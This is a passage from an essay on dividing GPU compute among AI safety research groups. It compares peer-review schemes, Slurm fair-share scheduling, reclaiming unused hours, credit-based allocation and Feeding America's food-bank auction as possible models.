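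The weakness of the bonus is that it rewards reviewers for predicting each other's opinions. A reviewer who sees promise in a strange proposal does better by ranking it low if the other reviewers will probably dislike it. In *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013), Parinaz Naghizadeh Ardabili and Mingyan Liu analysed a version of the method and found that it disadvantages controversial proposals and that its incentives are too weak to stop even two applicants from colluding. AI safety researchers disagree about basic questions, such as whether experiments on today's models are useful, so a bonus for consensus would do more damage here than in most fields. The UK rules don't include such a bonus.

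UKRI's separate pools, in which nobody reviews a direct rival, are a better safeguard. But each pool's budget is fixed, even if one pool contains most of the good proposals. *Strategyproof peer selection using randomization, partitioning, and apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to let each pool's share vary. Each applicant divides the same number of points among proposals in other pools, and each pool's share of the awards matches its share of all the points. With four pools and 20 awards, a pool that collects 35% of the points gets seven awards instead of five. Applicants can't increase their own pool's share, because all their points go to other pools.

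Using the median also protects against a single hostile score, since the median of four, four, four, four and one is four. But medians of star ratings often tie, and the operator would need a random draw to break the ties.

### What the trials found

NSF tested a version of the Merrifield and Saari method in 2013, in an engineering programme on sensors. It received 131 proposals, and each applicant reviewed seven other proposals, with a bonus for agreeing with the other reviewers. Seven reviews is about twice as many as most grant proposals get. No published comparison seems to show whether the winners did better research than applicants chosen by an ordinary panel.

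In a 2018 trial at the European Southern Observatory, 172 applicants for telescope time volunteered to review eight proposals each, which the observatory's usual panels also assessed. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues reported in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) that the applicants' results were statistically the same as a traditional panel's. Panels don't agree closely with each other, so this is a lower standard than it sounds. The trial had no effect on who got telescope time, so nobody could gain by marking down a rival. It is therefore weak evidence about whether applicants would do so when they could gain.

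ALMA, a large radio observatory in Chile, used distributed review for 1,497 proposals in 2021, with real awards at stake. Each of the more than 1,000 reviewers had to rank ten proposals for every one they had submitted. According to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 2021 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer and colleagues, 2022), about 90% of assignments matched the reviewer's expertise, and applicants rated 73% of the comments as helpful. They rated students' comments about as highly as senior researchers'. They complained mainly about the quality of some comments and how widely rankings of the same proposal varied.

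These results suggest that, in a large field, applicants can review about as well as a panel. They are weak evidence about a safety pool with 40 applicants, many of whom have worked together. Anonymity would be weak because an experienced reader can often guess who wrote a proposal. Applicants would also be showing their closest competitors unpublished ideas and, in some cases, instructions for getting around a model's safeguards.

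Distributed review seems most suitable for medium-sized awards from a safety pool, with separate pools, median scores and a technical review by staff. Proposals that describe dangerous methods should go to a few committee members who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. The largest requests should also go to these members, because a group asking for a third of the hours should have to answer questions from people who aren't competing for the rest.

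## What happens when needs change during the year?

Suppose a committee awards a group 100,000 GPU-hours for the calendar year. In March the group's engineer leaves. In June a company releases a model that the group wants to test immediately, and in September half the field is finishing papers for the same conference. The award stays the same, but how much research it supports depends on how the operator turns awards into machine time and whether groups can give up hours in a quiet month and get them back in a busy one.

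### Budgets, blocks and shares

An operator can treat an award as a budget of hours, which limits how much computing a group uses in a year but not when it uses it. Argonne LCRC, a computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, measures use in node-hours, where a node is one machine in a cluster. On its Swing cluster, a node-hour equals 8 GPU-hours, so a ten-hour job on two nodes takes 160 GPU-hours off the group's balance. The centre doesn't deduct the time if a system error crashes the job.

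The operator can also reserve a block of machines. In 2013, OLCF's *Documents & Forms* defined a reservation on Oak Ridge's supercomputers as a set of processors held for a user or group between a fixed start and end. This is the only way to promise a group 64 GPUs on a particular Monday, but it leaves GPUs idle beforehand. If jobs can last 48 hours, then from Saturday the scheduler can't start any job on those GPUs that would run past the reservation's start. If the GPUs then fall idle at a steady rate, each waits 24 hours on average, and the pool loses about 1,500 GPU-hours before the reserved job begins. Short jobs can fill some of the gaps.

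Canada's national machines use target shares instead. A storage award of 100 terabytes becomes a limit of 100 terabytes, according to SHARCNET's *Webinar 2025 What exactly is a Resource Allocation Competition (RAC) Compute Award?* (2025). A compute award becomes a target percentage of a cluster, which affects how soon the group's jobs start. On a cluster of 256 GPUs, an award of 100,000 GPU-hours is about 4.5% of the year's capacity, or an average of 11 GPUs.

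### How the queue enforces a share

Many centres use a scheduling program called Slurm. Its older method of enforcing shares, which SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* sets out, gives each group a number between 0 and 1:

F = 2^(−U/S)

S is the group's share of the machine, and U is its fraction of everyone's recent use. A group with no recent use gets 1, and one that has used exactly its share gets 0.5. A group's next job starts sooner if its number is higher.

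Suppose group A has a 75% share and group B has 25%, and each accounts for half of recent use. A's priority factor is 2^(−0.50/0.75), or 0.63, and B's is 2^(−0.50/0.25), or 0.25. A's jobs therefore go ahead of B's until A's use has caught up with its share. If A has no jobs waiting, B can use the whole machine.

Slurm adds this number to other factors, such as how long a job has waited. In a sample configuration from SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, the fair-share number is worth up to 10,000 points and two weeks of waiting is worth 1,000. A's lead over B is 3,800 points, so B's jobs can't overtake A's by waiting.

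Since release 19.05, Slurm has by default used a different method, described in SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*. It divides each group's share by its use, then ranks the users by the result, and only their order affects the score. Suppose A has caught up and now accounts for 76% of recent use, just over its share. The older formula gives A 0.495 and B 0.514, a gap of about 190 points, which a job from A can make up by waiting less than three days longer. With one user in each group, the newer method gives B 1.0 and A 0.5, a gap of 5,000 points.

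In the mailing-list exchange *Understanding fairshare factor*, Kadlof and Roche (2022) discuss how priority flips between extremes when only two accounts compete and one or the other moves ahead. A national centre with thousands of users would hardly notice, but a safety pool with a few groups might. SchedMD suggests giving the fair-share number much less weight under the newer method, and a small pool should follow that advice or choose the older formula.

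### Why a share doesn't guarantee hours today

A good fair-share number puts a job at the front of the queue, but it doesn't free any GPUs. If the group with the 4.5% share wants 64 GPUs on the day a new model comes out, it may have to wait up to two days for other groups' jobs to end. One day on 64 GPUs uses as many GPU-hours as five or six days at the group's average rate, so its later jobs fall back in the queue. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada says groups are less likely to reach their targets if they compute in bursts.

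Saving up doesn't help much either, because past use counts for less over time. Slurm's default half-life is seven days, so an hour used a week ago counts half as much as one used today, and an hour used four weeks ago counts one-sixteenth as much. A group that has been using exactly its share has a fair-share factor of 0.5. If it then stops while the rest of the machine stays busy, its factor rises to 0.96 after four weeks, but only to 1.0 after six months. An operator can choose a longer half-life, but then a group that had one busy month waits longer to regain its priority.

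Conference deadlines make this worse because everyone's burst comes at the same time. The Center for AI Safety already warns its users about those weeks, but we found no figures on how much demand rises. Suppose ten groups have equal shares of 100 GPUs, and in the four weeks before a deadline eight of them want 30 GPUs each and the other two want 10 each. Total demand is 260 GPUs, so the queue gives each group about 10. Each of the eight then gets about 6,720 GPU-hours instead of 20,160, even though no group has broken a rule or exceeded its award.

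The operator can anticipate some changes in demand if applicants forecast their use by quarter. NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, collects such forecasts, and its *Allocation Reductions* explains that staff work with users early in the year if too much use is forecast for one quarter. A safety pool would need monthly forecasts to identify the rise in demand before a conference deadline. It could also deduct 1.5 hours from an award for each hour used in a busy week, which would encourage groups with flexible plans to run their jobs earlier. Forecasts can't help when a company releases an important model without notice and six groups want to test it the same week.

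### Taking back unused hours

The Department of Energy's ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) recovers hours from slow projects on two fixed dates. Its year runs from July to June. The DOE Office of Science publishes these cuts for the current year:

| Date | Part of the award used so far | Cut to the unused balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Less than 10% | 25% |
| 1 November 2026 | 10% to 25% | 15% |
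| 1 March 2027 | Less than 25% | 50% |
| 1 March 2027 | 25% to 50% | 25% |

A project working at an even pace would have used a third of its award by November and two-thirds by March, so the rule allows for a slow start. It is stricter than in the 2024–25 year, when the DOE Office of Science made a single cut in mid-January, using the percentages that now apply in November.

Suppose a project awarded 1,000,000 hours has used 80,000 by 1 November. It loses a quarter of the remaining 920,000, or 230,000 hours. By 1 March it has used 200,000 hours in total and has 570,000 left. If usage is measured against the original award, the project has used 20% and loses half of its remaining hours. If usage is measured against the reduced award of 770,000, it has used 26% and loses a quarter, which is 142,500 fewer hours lost. The published rule doesn't specify which award to use, so a safety pool that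 copies the table should settle this in advance.

It should also publish the rule in only one place. ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, from the Argonne centre that runs two of the programme's machines, describes a different ALCC rule. Under that version, projects must use half their award within seven months, and the centre deducts any unused part of that half.

Lead researchers get an email two weeks before each cut and can ask for an exemption up to a week before it. Under INCITE, a separate programme for very large projects, Argonne decides each cut in discussion with the researchers, up to a published maximum. A project that has used less than a tenth of its award by 1 September can lose up to 75% of what is left.

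NERSC's programmes move hours around during the year because projects use their awards at different rates. On 1 April 2024, only 27% of its projects were on pace to use at least 90% of their GPU award, while another 7.3% had already used that much. By 1 October the figures were 39.7% and 23.9%. A group that ran out in June can't use hundreds of thousands of unused hours in another account unless somebody transfers them. Projects that had used up their 2024 award could still run jobs in NERSC's overrun queue.

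A fixed schedule of cuts penalizes a group that plans to write software for three months and then compute heavily. NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions*, from a US energy laboratory, avoids this by measuring each project against its own plan. In its example, two projects each have 100,000 units and use 9,000 in the first quarter. The project that planned to use 25,000 that quarter loses 55% of that amount, or 13,750 units, while the one that planned to use 10,000 loses nothing.

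Groups can protect themselves by planning to do most of their computing late in the year, but if they all do, the last quarter will be overcrowded. NLR's method therefore works best together with NERSC's check on the combined forecast.

Hours recovered in November are useful only to groups that can start using them quickly. The committee should have a list of such groups ready, including good proposals that narrowly missed an award and projects that are about to run out of hours. The UK gives top-ups to projects in the second group.

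### When it pays to waste hours

Under a use-it-or-lose-it rule, a group may run pointless jobs to keep its remaining hours. The ALCC thresholds create a strong incentive to do this. Suppose a project has used 90,000 of its 1,000,000 hours in late October. If it does nothing, it loses a quarter of its remaining hours and keeps 682,500. If it spends 11,000 hours on pointless jobs, it passes the 10% mark, loses only 15% and keeps about 764,000, which is about 82,000 more. The email reminder includes the project's current use and arrives early enough for the project to run these jobs.

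A sliding scale removes this reward. The operator could take back half of the gap between a project's use and a target of, say, 250,000 hours. The project would lose 80,000 hours if it did nothing and 74,500 if it wasted 11,000 first, so the waste would save it only 5,500 hours.

Unused hours expire at the end of the year, so a group loses nothing by using them on runs it doesn't need. The operator will have trouble spotting these runs, because repeating an old experiment with a different random seed looks like honest work and may even be slightly useful. Nobody seems to have measured how much computing research groups waste this way.

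A better approach is to reward groups for the hours they release. If a group that hands back 5,000 hours in March gets higher priority for GPUs in September, it has a reason to tell the operator early that its engineer has left.

### Karma

The equal awards rule has no memory. If the operator applies it afresh each week, a group that gave up its GPUs last week gets no extra this week. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) warns that over time this can be extremely unfair. Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023), in *Karma*, propose a remedy in which users earn credits by giving up resources. Adapted to blocks of GPUs, it works like this:

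1. Every group has an equal share of the blocks. The operator guarantees it a fraction of that share, called α, and puts the rest in a common pool. In return, each group receives free credits every period.
2. At the start of each period, groups report how many blocks they need. A group that needs less than its guarantee donates the difference, and earns one credit for each donated block that another group uses.
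3. A group that needs more than its guarantee borrows blocks at a price of one credit each.
4. If there aren't enough blocks, the next one always goes to the borrower with the most credits. If there are more than enough, groups borrow donated blocks before common ones, starting with those from the donor with the fewest credits.

The paper's example has three groups and six blocks, so an equal share is two blocks. With α at 0.5, each group is guaranteed one block and receives one free credit per period. Each group starts with six credits. Over five periods, the groups all need the same total number of blocks, but at different times.

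| Period | Blocks for A | Blocks for B | Blocks for C | Credits afterwards (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6, 7, 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 8 | |

C needs little at first, so by the fourth period it has the most credits. Demand then exceeds supply, and C gets all three blocks that aren't guaranteed to anyone. If the operator had applied equal awards separately in each period, A would have received 10 blocks in total, B 9 and C 5.

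Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that no block goes unused while a group wants it. They also prove that each period's division makes the smallest total any group has received so far as large as possible, given the earlier divisions, and that no group can get more useful blocks by exaggerating its needs, even if it colludes with others.

A group can sometimes gain by understating its needs, because it saves credits for later. The gain is at most 50%, and the group would have to know everyone's future demands. If it guesses wrong, its total can shrink by a factor of (n + 2)/2, where n is the number of groups. With ten groups, it could end up with a sixth of what it would have received by reporting its needs honestly.

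All of these proofs are for α = 0, when groups have no guaranteed blocks. *Credit Fairness* (2026) reports that nobody has formally analysed the version with guaranteed blocks, which is probably the better choice for a research pool.

Vuppalapati and colleagues also tested the system on Amazon's cloud, using real demand data from 100 customers of the database company Snowflake. The system divided computer memory among these users for 15 minutes, adjusting the shares every second. The best-served user received four times as much memory as the worst-served with equal awards each second, and 1.5 times as much with Karma. Both methods used about 95% of the memory. Some users always asked for at least their equal share, whether they needed it or not. When they switched to honest requests, the fraction of their demand that the system met rose by a factor of 1.17 to 1.6.

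These results are encouraging, but a system can move memory between users far more easily than a research pool can move training runs. The test had 900 periods to even out the totals, while a pool that redivided its GPUs weekly would have 52 in a year. Karma also hands out blocks one at a time. If a group needs 64 GPUs to run a job at all and the pool has only 40 to lend, Karma still offers it 40. Vuppalapati and colleagues leave such all-or-nothing jobs to future work.

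Safety groups also differ in size, so in a weighted version, groups with larger shares spend fewer credits per borrowed block. If one of four groups has 40% of the shares and the others have 20% each, the large group spends 0.625 credits per borrowed block and the others spend 1.25. Groups that join later start with the average number of credits.

### Bidding with invented money

Under Karma, the group with the most credits gets the next block even if its job could wait. Bidding lets a group save its credits for the week when it needs them most.

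In *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968), Ivan Sutherland described an auction at Harvard in which people used an artificial currency called yen to bid for time on a shared PDP-1 computer. More important projects had more yen, and prices rose and fell with demand. Sutherland reported that the auction avoided the swings in use that often came with monthly accounts, as users rushed to spend what they had left.

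Credits that users can sell for real money would favour rich groups. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) makes this objection and proposes a bidding system in which people can earn credits only by letting someone else go first. (Vuppalapati's system is also called Karma but works differently.) In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Nax and colleagues (2024) tested such credits in an online experiment and found that participants did better overall, even without training.

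### How food banks replaced a formula with an auction

The best evidence on artificial currencies comes from Feeding America, a nonprofit that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks. Until 2005 it allocated food by a needs-based formula. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast 2017) describes how that system worked and how Prendergast and others redesigned it.

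Feeding America ranked food banks by comparing each one's need, estimated mainly from the number of poor people in its area, with how much food it had already received. The bank at the top of the list got a call offering it a truckload and had four to six hours to decide. If it refused, the load still counted as food received. As the formula's designers intended, a bank with 1% more need got about 1% more food. But the formula counted a pound of potatoes the same as a pound of cereal, and the Idaho food bank was once offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them.

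Feeding America couldn't fix this by improving the formula, because it supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest. A compute committee has a similar problem when it doesn't know how busy a group's own machines are or which experiment is urgent this week.

Eight food bank directors, three Feeding America staff and four University of Chicago academics spent over a year designing a replacement. Many directors distrusted markets, and one told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." Under the new system, each food bank receives an artificial currency called shares, in proportion to the same measure of need. It can make sealed bids on truckloads twice each weekday, and about 50 truckloads are on offer per day. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid.

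At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks in proportion to need. If they spent 10,000 shares, a bank with 2% of the total need gets 200. Food banks can save shares without losing any. They can also auction food they don't want and keep the proceeds. Bids on unpopular loads can go as low as minus 2,000 shares, which means the winner receives shares for taking the food.

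Several rules protect small food banks, which may have only a handful of staff:

- Feeding America lists all food at least two hours before bidding closes, and bids are sealed, so nobody gains by watching the screen until the last second.
- Two or more food banks can bid together and split a truckload.
- A food bank can describe what it needs to a Feeding America employee, who bids on its behalf.
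- Food banks with below-median need can borrow enough shares to buy a popular load. They pay no interest, and repay with at least half of the shares they receive each night.
- A committee of three food bank directors can grant extra shares to a bank with a need that the formula misses, such as the closure of a large local factory.

Before the first real auction, food banks practised on the system for three months. Within half a year of the launch, 97% of them had won at least one load, according to The Week's *What happens when America's Soviet-style food banks embrace free-market economics?*

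Prendergast (2022) found that food banks chose very different food from what the queue had given them. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. He estimates that reallocating the food raised its value by 21%, or \$115 million a year, and that collecting food from closer donors saved another \$16 million. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds, although other causes could have contributed. Prendergast helped design the system, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that food banks were still using it twenty years later.

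### Would this work for a few unequal safety groups?

Under the auction, Feeding America still uses the needs formula to set each food bank's budget, and the bidding determines only which loads go where. A safety pool's committee would likewise need to decide how many credits each group gets. Groups could then use the credits to choose between a small block now and a large one in September, or to outbid others for the week after a model release.

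Prices could also ease the crowding before conference deadlines. If 64 GPUs for three days cost 200 credits in July and 900 in the week before a deadline, a group with flexible plans would do its computing in July. Under a fair-share queue, the group has little reason to do this, because holding back now hardly raises its priority a month later.

A market with few bidders has problems that the food banks don't have. Food banks bid on about 250 loads a week, so they can look up the usual winning bid for a truckload of pasta. A pool that auctioned one large block a week would give groups only 52 winning bids a year to compare. If only two groups needed 64 GPUs, they could also agree to take turns and bid one credit each. That does no harm if nobody else wants the block, but the credits they save would let them outbid smaller groups later.

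Giving spent credits back to everyone also favours large groups when the pool has few members. An average food bank that spends 1,000 shares gets back about 5 that night. But in a pool of ten groups, one with 30% of the budget would get back 300 of every 1,000 credits it spent, while one with 5% would get back 50. The small group would therefore give up 950 credits to bid 1,000, and the large group could bid about 1,360 for the same 950. The operator can prevent this by dividing the credits each group spends among the other groups only.

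Bids also can't show which research matters most to the public. A food bank's clients eat the food it buys, so its bids are a fair guide to what they need, but a safety group's bid only shows how much it wants a block compared with its other uses for the credits. If one group bids 500 credits to finish a paper and another bids 400 to test a newly released model for dangerous abilities, the first group gets the block. The committee should keep some hours outside the auction for urgent work. At Feeding America, food bank directors decide such exceptions, but AI safety is a small field where the directors of other groups would be close rivals, so people from outside should decide.

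The protections for small food banks would be useful in any case. A group with no engineer could ask computing staff to bid on its behalf. Two groups that each need 32 GPUs could share a block of 64, and a newcomer could borrow credits for its first large run.

An operator could test this with a small part of the pool. A tenth of an 800,000-hour pool is enough for 17 blocks of 64 GPUs for three days each. Groups could practise with pretend bids for a few months, as the food banks did, while the rest of the pool ran on ordinary target shares. If only two or three groups ever bid for the same block, a booking calendar with a draw for contested weeks would be enough and much easier to run.
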